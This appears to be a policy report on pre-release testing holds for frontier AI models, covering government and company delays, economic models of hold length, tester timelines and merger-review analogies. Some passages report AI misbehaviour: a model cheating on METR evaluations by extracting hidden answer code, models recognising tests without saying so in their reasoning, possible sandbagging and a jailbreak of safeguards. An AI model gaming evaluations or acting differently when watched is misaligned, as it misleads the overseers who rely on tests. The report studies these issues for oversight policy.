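The longest wait of the summer with known dates was one OpenAI imposed on itself. Its *preparedness framework* is a set of internal rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the precautions the company must take. A model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In early August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to do this. It slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

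Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, dates the start of the pause to about a month before the launch, making it longer than either of the government's June restrictions. OpenAI released Astra to a limited number of organisations on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to get access within days, but the strongest hacking functions were limited to a small group of trusted testers.

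OpenAI spent the month testing Astra and working on safeguards, and it still considered the model dangerous in the wrong hands. Astra was the first model that the company placed at the critical level, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Splitting the release let OpenAI sell the model's other abilities without offering its hacking functions to everyone.

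Unlike the government's restrictions, this wait had a threshold written down in advance. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and decided when the extra testing was enough, all while rivals' models were on sale. A company can also shorten such a wait without telling anyone. Outsiders did get some view of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, lists evaluations by Britain's institute of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

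Later that month OpenAI held back another model. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 would probably be late.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside testers before launch included Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The model was Anthropic's first release since the company called for "pacing the frontier", a slower and more careful advance in AI capabilities.

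The length of government reviews since August is harder to establish. For Astra, Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's later Fable 5.2, public accounts give the release date but not the date when a government tester first received the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviews have become faster or slower since GPT-5.6. If the law required developers and testers to publish both dates for each model, it would reveal no secrets about the tests, and Congress would have evidence for choosing between 21, 30 and 45 days.

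### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had finished with them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

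The last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. British testers had worked on Fable 5 before its June launch, and OpenAI published their evaluations of Astra on the day that model came out. Both facts are compatible with a rule that Americans go first and the British follow before launch, but not with a rule that excluded the British. By then, Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the British institute and had announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

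The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, and The Straits Times described it as a softer stance on international safety work. Two days earlier the president's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The request delayed testing, not release, but a hold with more than one tester could run into the same problem. Suppose that British testers need 21 days to test Calder's model Heron, from the earlier example. If they start alongside the Americans on 2 February, they finish on 22 February. If they have to wait until the Americans finish on 17 March, they start on 18 March and finish on 7 April. Under a 30-day default-proceed rule, Calder could have released Heron on 4 March, two weeks before the British began. A fixed-length hold with several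 testers therefore works only if each tester has a set share of the time or all of them work at once.

### Does release now need approval?

Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of current practice. The White House denies this.

The evidence that the government approves releases is strongest for models with advanced hacking skills. The Commerce Department decided when Mythos 5 could return and who could have it first, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after the administration agreed. Anthropic also said it was coordinating wider access to Mythos 5.1 with the government. In these cases, a request is hard to distinguish in practice from a requirement.

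There is much less evidence about other releases. Opus 5.5 and Astra came out without any public sign of official approval, although an official may have approved them privately. The administration also gave way on British testing, which suggests that its requests are negotiable. A developer seems to need the government's agreement when officials object, and they seem to object mainly over cybersecurity. A model with dangerous biological capabilities might be released without anyone raising the issue.

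Officials could change this informal system in a day when they had made a mistake, which is an advantage over a statute, but developers cannot plan under it. The table compares the American cases with the parts that a designed hold would have.

| Case | What made the developer wait | Length | Published test for release | Deadline for a decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control directive | 18 days; 14 for selected defenders using Mythos 5 | None known | None known | No route announced; courts have limited power to review export controls |
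| GPT-5.6 | Government request | 13 days after the partner release | None known, though CAISI ran tests | None known | No formal decision to appeal |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own framework | About a month | OpenAI's threshold for the "critical" level | None known | Not applicable |
| British access to new models | Government request | 17 days between press reports of the request and of its end | American testers finish first | None known | No formal decision to appeal |

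The requests give developers the least protection, even though they look the mildest. A company can ask a lawyer whether an order is lawful, but if it agrees to a request, it gives up the argument that the hold is unlawful, and officials never have to write down their reasons.

### China's filing system

China has had a formal system of approval before launch since its *Interim Measures* on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, it applies through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and launches after the national office has accepted the filing. Because the company has to wait for acceptance, the system works as a default-block rule, although the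 word "filing" suggests a notice requirement.

Chinese developers know more about how their models will be tested than OpenAI did in June. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. Most of the testing concerns what a chatbot says, so the results give a regulator little evidence about whether the model could help someone break into a power station.

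The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator to respond. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. Much of that wait came before the rules existed, and the first approvals were granted about two weeks after the rules took effect. Some later applicants had more difficulty. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's first attempt had failed for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. The regulator had still accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the lack of a deadline did not stop launches.

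China's filing duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can use a model internally, or offer it only to users abroad, without filing. Publishing a model's weights is not in itself a public service, so the duty does not clearly cover open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

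## What theory says about hold length and default rules

China's regulator works without a deadline, while the American texts that set one specify 21, 30 or 45 days. Economists treat this choice as a *stopping problem*, in which someone gathers evidence bit by bit and must decide when to stop and act. Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as the expected harm it averts exceeds the losses it causes.

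In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald solved the classic version of the problem of when to stop gathering evidence and make a decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019) describes Wald's version as one in which the same person pays for the research and makes the decision. That person continues while the evidence is mixed, approves once it is favourable enough, and rejects once it is bad enough. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) applied the same reasoning to a drug regulator. Trial results reveal a drug's danger gradually and with a lot of noise, and each new batch shifts the regulator's estimate less than the last. In Carpenter's model, the regulator should sometimes keep waiting even when the drug already looks safe enough, because later results might change that estimate and an approval is hard to reverse.

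### The simple case

Carpenter's mathematics is heavy, but a cruder version gives a usable formula. Let *p* be the chance that a finished AI model has a serious flaw, *L* the loss if the flaw reaches the public, and *c* the cost of each day of delay. Suppose the testers have the same chance of finding the flaw on each day they keep looking, and need *T* days on average. By day *t* they will have found it with probability 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. Suppose also that the developer repairs at once whatever they find. A hold of *t* days then has an expected cost of

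*ct* + *pL*e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

The first part is the cost of delay, which falls on every model whether or not it has a flaw. The second is the expected harm from flaws that the testers miss. The total is lowest when one more day costs exactly as much as the harm it averts, so that *c* = (*pL*/*T*)e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. Solving for *t* gives the best length:

*t* = *T* ln(*pL*/*Tc*)

If *pL* is smaller than *Tc*, the logarithm is negative and the best hold is no hold.

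Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so this example uses illustrative values of 2% for *p*, $10 billion for *L*, 10 days for *T* and $5 million for *c*. The loss is ten times the property-damage threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, and the daily cost is roughly the daily revenue of the smallest company in that bill's top tier. With these values, *pL* is $200 million, *Tc* is $50 million, and the best hold is 10 × ln 4, or about 14 days. The first day of testing averts about $19 million of expected harm, the fourteenth $5.2 million and the fifteenth $4.7 million, which is less than the $5 million cost of another day.

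By day 14 the testers have found three-quarters of the flaws they could find. A 14-day hold costs about $119 million in delay and remaining harm combined, compared with $200 million for no hold. A 30-day hold would cost $160 million and a 45-day hold $227 million, so on these numbers a 45-day hold is worse than no hold.

The best hold length varies a good deal with the inputs. It is 37 days for a loss of $100 billion and zero for a loss of $1 billion. If delay costs $1 million a day, the best hold is 30 days, and at $20 million a day it is zero. Solving the formula for the loss instead, with *p* still at 2%, shows how large a loss someone must assume to favour a given hold.

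| Hold | *T* = 10 days, *c* = $5 million | *T* = 10 days, *c* = $1 million | *T* = 30 days, *c* = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 21 days | $20 billion | $4 billion | $15 billion |
| 30 days | $50 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 45 days | $225 billion | $45 billion | $34 billion |
| 90 days | $20 trillion | $4 trillion | $150 billion |

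On these assumptions, the 90-day window in the early draft of the June order makes sense only if testing is slow and the possible loss is very large.

Slow testing does not always justify a longer hold, though. In the first example, doubling *T* to 20 days leaves the best hold at 14 days, and at 40 days the best hold is zero, because a slow tester finds too little per day to justify the delay. Faster testing helps more than a longer hold. Cutting *T* to 5 days shortens the best hold to about 10 days and lowers the total cost by $42 million for a single model, roughly four times the lower estimate of CAISI's annual funding.

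The formula also supports different holds for different kinds of release. With *T* and *c* as in the first example, a hold is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds $2.5 billion. The loss may stay below that figure for an online service but exceed it for published weights. Warner's bill sets a 21-day hold for both.

### When the deadline passes

Suppose the hold ends before the testers finish. Under a default-proceed rule, the expected cost is *p* times the share of flaws still undetected times *L*. Under a default-block rule, it is *c* times the number of extra days. If the testers have found half of the flaws, releasing the model has an expected cost of 2% × ½ × $10 billion, or $100 million, the same as 20 extra days of delay. Default-block is therefore cheaper only if the testers need fewer than 20 more days.

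The 20-day break-even point assumes that testers find every remaining flaw in the extra time. If they only continue at their earlier pace, they will miss some flaws, and the break-even point falls to about 16 days. In that case, extending the hold by seven days and then releasing the model leads to the smallest total loss.

These calculations also assume that the testers have seen nothing suspicious. But in the Heron example, the model had already broken into a simulated network with expert guidance. If that raised the chance of a serious flaw from 2% to 20%, the expected loss from releasing Heron would be $2 billion, as much as 400 days of delay would cost. The testers' findings by the deadline can therefore matter far more than how late they are. This is a reason to let testers extend the hold only if they state a specific finding.

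Another problem with a default-block rule is that a model stays blocked if the tester never finishes. Carpenter proved that even a regulator with no formal power to reject products will leave some waiting forever. The wait is justified for products whose estimated danger never falls far enough, but a developer cannot easily tell whether its product is one of them or the agency is just slow.

Henry and Ottaviani studied who should control the end of testing. They split Wald's single decision-maker into a developer, who pays for the research and gains from approval even if the product is bad, and a regulator, who gains from approval only if the product is good. A regulator that can always ask for more evidence without paying for it sets too high a standard, so developers abandon some good products early. Both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a fixed, somewhat more lenient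 standard. When research or delay is expensive enough, society does better still if the developer can end the research and make the regulator decide on the existing evidence. If research and delay cost nothing, the ranking reverses, and letting the developer end the research allows too many harmful products through.

That power resembles a firm deadline with no extension. However, Henry and Ottaviani's set-up only loosely fits an AI hold. Government testers do much of the research on AI models themselves, and the regulator in the set-up must approve, whereas a default-proceed rule lets a release go ahead if the regulator does not respond. Henry and Ottaviani's results therefore support firm deadlines and published standards better than they support default-proceed.

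### How much progress fits into a hold

The daily cost of delay depends partly on how fast rival models improve. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

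That doubling time is just under 110 days. At that rate, the frontier advances by about 21% during a 30-day hold (2<sup>30/110</sup> ≈ 1.21) and by about 77% during a 90-day hold. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A model held at that level would face rivals at about 33 hours after 30 days, or 48 hours after 90, if those rivals did not have to wait. The lag does not accumulate from one model to the next if the developer can train the next model while testers examine the current one.

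These percentages depend on the trend used. When METR (2026) revised its first set of tasks in January, it noted that horizons on that set had doubled around every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 30 days amount to 10% and 90 days to 34%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times moved by less than 10%, which would put the earlier 30-day figure between 19% and 23%.

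The value of a 21% gain is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models do at work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, customers lose less from a month's wait than one would estimate from the benchmark. Since METR's tasks are largely software work, the doubling time is a poor guide to how quickly biological risk grows.

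Under the simple formula, rapid progress is not in itself a reason for shorter holds. If a more capable model is twice as valuable and twice as dangerous, *L* and *c* both double and the best hold stays the same.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy where industries can switch one by one to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some of them will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then speed up. Adoption should be slower if the technology grows faster, because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, while a short delay matters little to a long and prosperous future. With a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if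 it grows by 3.8%. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this finding about growth to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

Their model assumes that learning comes with time alone, over decades, so it cannot help anyone choose between 21 and 30 days. They also stress that their parameter values are very uncertain. Their point about private incentives applies more readily to hold periods. Companies bear only part of the harm they cause, so they adopt too early. In the 14-day example, a developer that bore the whole cost of delay but a quarter or less of the loss would choose not to wait at all.

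### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a flaw is fixed as soon as it is found. Suppose a repair takes 10 days. Adding 10 days to every hold would cost $50 million per model. If the government could instead stop only the models in which testers have found a flaw, 1.5% of models would wait the extra 10 days, at an average cost of $750,000 per model across all models. Lengthening every hold is therefore a very expensive substitute for a power to stop individual releases. Some repairs, such as patches to thousands of hospital systems, are also outside the developer's control and may take longer than any hold under discussion.

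It also assumes a tester that weighs harms and benefits as society would. Carpenter's regulator instead protects its reputation, which suffers when an approved product hurts people and does not recover after a recall. The regulator feels the losses from delay only through pressure from companies and from patients who want the drug. A tester that counted only a fifth of the losses from delay would want the 30-day hold in the example above, not the 14-day one. A tester inside an administration eager to beat China might feel the opposite pressure and stop testing too soon. Carpenter also found that companies with many past submissions get faster approvals, sometimes even with a worse safety record, because the regulator knows them better. OpenAI and Anthropic might gain the same advantage over newcomers.

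Developers can also respond strategically to a hold. A company might test less itself if the government will look for flaws anyway, which raises *p*, or file an unfinished version early to start the clock. An earlier draft of *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014) allowed for a developer that withholds information from the regulator. Carpenter considered whether companies might submit frivolous products to become familiar to the regulator, and thought it unlikely because developing a drug is expensive, but filing notice of a slightly altered AI model could be cheap. One possible remedy is to change who pays for the evidence. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies a scheme in which the regulator pays part of the cost of a trial and keeps asking for more results until it approves the product or the developer gives up.

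If a Chinese laboratory is about to publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, a hold on an American one averts only part of the loss. If three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway, the effective loss in the example falls to $2.5 billion and the best hold falls to zero days. But the daily cost of a hold is also lower for the country than for the company, because a customer who moves from Calder to another American developer loses little.

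The largest gap is that nobody knows *p* or *L*. With *T* at 10 days, a tenfold error in either one changes the hold length by 23 days, nearly the difference between Warner's 21 days and the blocked Senate bill's 45. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) looked for rules that hold up well when the regulator does not know what a company has learned or how much of the harm the company takes into account. The best was an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how widely a company may deploy or scale a technology at any given time, adjusted as evidence comes in. They proved that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee, and that among rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

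A plain hold is a crude speed limit because it allows no release until the last day and sets no limit afterwards. A staged release, from a few trusted partners to paying customers and then to everyone, comes closer to the ideal if test results decide when each step happens. A developer can widen access to an online service gradually, but publishing the weights removes the limit in a single step.

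## How long it takes to test a frontier model

The best length for a hold depends on how fast testers find flaws, and nobody has published a figure for that. The nearest evidence is how long outside testers have had with models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects reported testing times from developers' system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the table names the document behind each figure.

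| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | OpenAI's system card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI's system card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days of access, three weeks of work | METR's report |
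| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before launch | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
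| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

Most of these testers had about a week, but the list covers only tests whose length someone published, so it may not be typical. The time a tester gets also varies from one model to the next. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, spent part of the weeks before Fable 5's launch attacking its safeguards, and got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 caused concern inside the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

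The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes a testing period of at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long.

### What the testers left undone

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

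Even with four weeks, METR tested GPT-5 on only a narrow set of questions, mainly whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself and evade control. It did not assess the model's alignment or the risk that people would misuse it, for example to make biological or chemical weapons. A government tester with the same four weeks would also have to cover misuse.

The clearest account of an inconclusive test is METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI held back in June. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded them. Counting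 them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, relying instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Another two weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped much, because the tasks were too easy to cheat on.

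### The steps of a test

Testers first need access to the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave METR the final version through its online interface, a second version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software. No published account gives the time this step takes. It could take a long time for a classified test, because the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology.

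The next step, running automated benchmarks, can take hours or days, but reading the results takes longer. IFP, a think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem, guessed by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. IFP also expects a good set of tests to last many years before it needs major updates. GPT-5.6's results and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggest that tests of hacking and software skill will need them much sooner.

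*Elicitation* means getting the model to show its full ability. Much of it consists of trying different *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and retry. Elicitation has no natural end, because testers cannot know what the next scaffold would reveal.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model or its safeguards by hand, takes the most people. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, a larger group than CAISI could assign. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days, and only on biology.

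Testers can report quickly if they only have to tell the developer. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Publication can take much longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessment with a date of 4 April. OpenAI also had a contractual right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6, although METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result.

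CAISI has stopped publishing its findings on frontier models. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking White House officials about reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News. This is partly why most of the evidence on testing time comes from METR and AISI.

The last step is fixing and retesting, and Fable 5 is the only case with well-documented dates. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak that prompted the June directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company responded by training a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and that the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

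The company fixed one narrow bypass and retested within the 18 days of the restriction, when it had strong reasons to hurry. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. A dangerous ability that safeguards could not contain would take longer to deal with, because the developer might have to retrain the model.

### Problems that more days would not solve

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that this happened at significant rates and that the model did not always mention it in its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass however many tests it is given.

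Testers with the right access can look for this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in its measurements. Anthropic went further with its own model and suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. An outside tester would need the model's weights to do that, and the NSA would have them under Senator Warner's bill.

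METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The product can also change after testing. Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card two days after launch because it had changed how the model's safeguards against helping rival AI developers worked. The June classifier was a second change within weeks. Outsiders also keep improving scaffolds after a release, so a model that could not complete an attack during the hold might do so with better tools three months later.

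When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it a low-risk incremental improvement, partly by comparing it with the GPT-5 evaluation from three months earlier. The new evaluation took two weeks instead of three. A rule could therefore set a shorter hold for modest updates, provided that someone other than the developer decides which updates are modest.

### Staff, budget and the queue

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI for 2026, and a $10 million government loan spread over two years adds $5 million a year, so its budget appears as both $10 million and $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. After IFP's allowances for support staff, overhead, contracts and computing, $15 million pays for roughly 29 technical employees. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* is consistent with this estimate, putting AISI's staff at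 more than three times CAISI's.

Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, and Anthropic released at least five leading models between February and early December 2026. If the other laboratories release models at a similar pace, 25 covered releases a year is a reasonable guess for how many would need testing. CAISI has worked at nearly that pace. Tom's Hardware reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, or roughly 20 a year since its first agreements with developers in 2024. But many of those were probably much shorter than the four weeks that the European code recommends.

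If half of the 29 people test unreleased models, and a full evaluation occupies seven of them for 28 days, CAISI has two teams, which together provide 730 team-days a year. Twenty-five evaluations would take 700 team-days. The teams can keep up if releases are evenly spaced, but if releases arrive at random, the standard approximation for such queues gives an average wait of about 160 days before a test begins. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the teams are busy. Here *ρ* is 96%, so the teams have little spare time to catch up after several launches close together.

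A third team would lower *ρ* to 64% and the average wait to under six days. At IFP's rate, its seven members would cost about $2.5 million a year, before support staff and computing. Alternatively, the two existing teams could shorten each test to 14 days, which would cut the average wait to about two days. Overloaded testers would probably shorten their tests, so the one-week tests in the table may reflect the testers' workload as well as the developers' hurry.

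The numbers of teams and people per test are guesses, and CAISI has other work, such as evaluating Chinese models. Khan makes the same point about a proposal that OpenAI published in June. It would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model but let the developer release the model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of loss of control.

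The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, enough for about 52 technical staff on the same assumptions. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it, and Sexton's memo asks for at least $100 million. CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. One director lasted a few days in April and the next resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

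### The Lawfare proposal

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), the Lawfare article with the election scenario, proposed that developers voluntarily let CAISI test models two or three weeks before general release. Ball and Frazier wrote it in May, a month before the executive order, and doubted that the president could compel testing under existing law. The Biden administration had required testing under the Defense Production Act, which exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence.

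Under their plan, if CAISI found that a model threatened critical systems, it would tell CISA, whose director could then decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". If the director decided that it was, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund would become available to pay for vulnerability checks and technical help for local governments and companies. Developers would take part to avoid blame for an attack they could have foreseen and to prevent a mandatory scheme.

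The legal trigger is the weakest part of the plan. Ball and Frazier think mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify, but a general rise in danger is not obviously a "specific" incident. Timing is also a problem because CISA can act only after CAISI reaches a conclusion, and a three-week test could easily use up the whole period. IFP noted that CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model weeks after its release. The plan also relies on publicly disclosed evaluations, which CAISI no longer provides.

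Two or three weeks is realistic as a testing period, though. Most testers in the table had less time, and developers have already agreed to a period of that length in a few cases.

### What 21, 30, 45 and 90 days could cover

A 21-day hold contains 15 working days, enough for automated tests, some elicitation and about a week of expert red-teaming, if access works on the first day and a team is free. METR's work on GPT-5 took about this long and did not cover biological weapons or hacking. If testers found a serious problem in the third week, there would be no time to fix it before the hold ended.

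Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, depending on the starting day, so a full evaluation under the European norm just fits, with no time left for a slow handover or a queue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding independent research centres to check the NSA's benchmarking, which it says would take extra time. Thirty days would be very tight if the NSA and those centres had to work one after the other.

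A 28-day evaluation followed by an 18-day repair like Fable 5's takes 46 days. A 45-day hold could cover both if testers reported problems as they found them and the developer started repairs before the evaluation ended. It could not also cover a second full evaluation of the repaired model.

Ninety days would allow that second evaluation, or the new experiments that Apollo had no time to develop. No outside tester has publicly documented testing one finished model for that long, so the benefit of the extra time is a guess. A 90-day hold would also overlap with the next release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released GPT-6 Astra 69 days later, so CAISI would have had both models to test at once.

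## Merger waiting periods in the United States

The AI texts that set a number of days apply the same number to every covered model. Under American merger law, companies wait about a month to close any large deal. For a small minority of deals they wait most of a year, and the length depends largely on how fast they answer the government's questions.

Congress created this system in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 because suing over a merger after it had closed often failed to repair the damage. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often closed doubtful deals before officials could study them. Even when the government proved a merger illegal, courts often would not break up the company. By then the buyer might have sold factories, dismissed key staff and ended research projects. Peter Rodino, the Act's main sponsor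 in the House, compared undoing a merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet", as quoted in *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins 2026), a Georgetown University course guide.

### From filing to closing

The Act, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies only to large deals. In 2026 the lowest threshold is $133.9 million. The companies' own size also matters, but only for deals up to about four times that amount. Everything the buyer will hold in the target after the deal counts toward the threshold, including earlier purchases, so a buyer cannot avoid filing by splitting a purchase into smaller ones.

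Both companies file a form with the FTC and the Justice Department, and the 30-day wait starts when the agencies have both forms. The wait is 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders. In that case the buyer's filing alone starts the wait, because otherwise a target could block an unwelcome takeover by never filing.

Both agencies read the forms and agree on which one will investigate. If the deal looks harmless, the companies may close after the 30 days, or sooner if the agencies end the wait early. An agency with doubts must issue a *second request*, a long demand for documents and data, within the 30 days. King & Spalding estimates that full compliance can take three to six months or more.

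The second request keeps the hold in place while the companies gather their answers. A further period of up to 30 days (10 for a cash tender offer) starts only when they have *substantially complied*, which roughly means that they have supplied what the agency asked for. Only a federal district court can extend this last period, and it must do so if a company has not substantially complied. A company that thinks the request is excessive can petition a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case.

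When the last waiting period ends, the companies may close the deal unless a court has stopped them, so this is a default-proceed rule. The government has to go to court to stop a deal, and the FTC now brings its merger challenges only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. The end of the wait does not make a merger legal, and under the Act the government can still sue at any later time, even if it did nothing during the wait.

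### How many deals get the long wait

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them. They opened an initial investigation in 9.7% and issued a second request in 2.1%.

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Share of eligible transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% |
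| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% |

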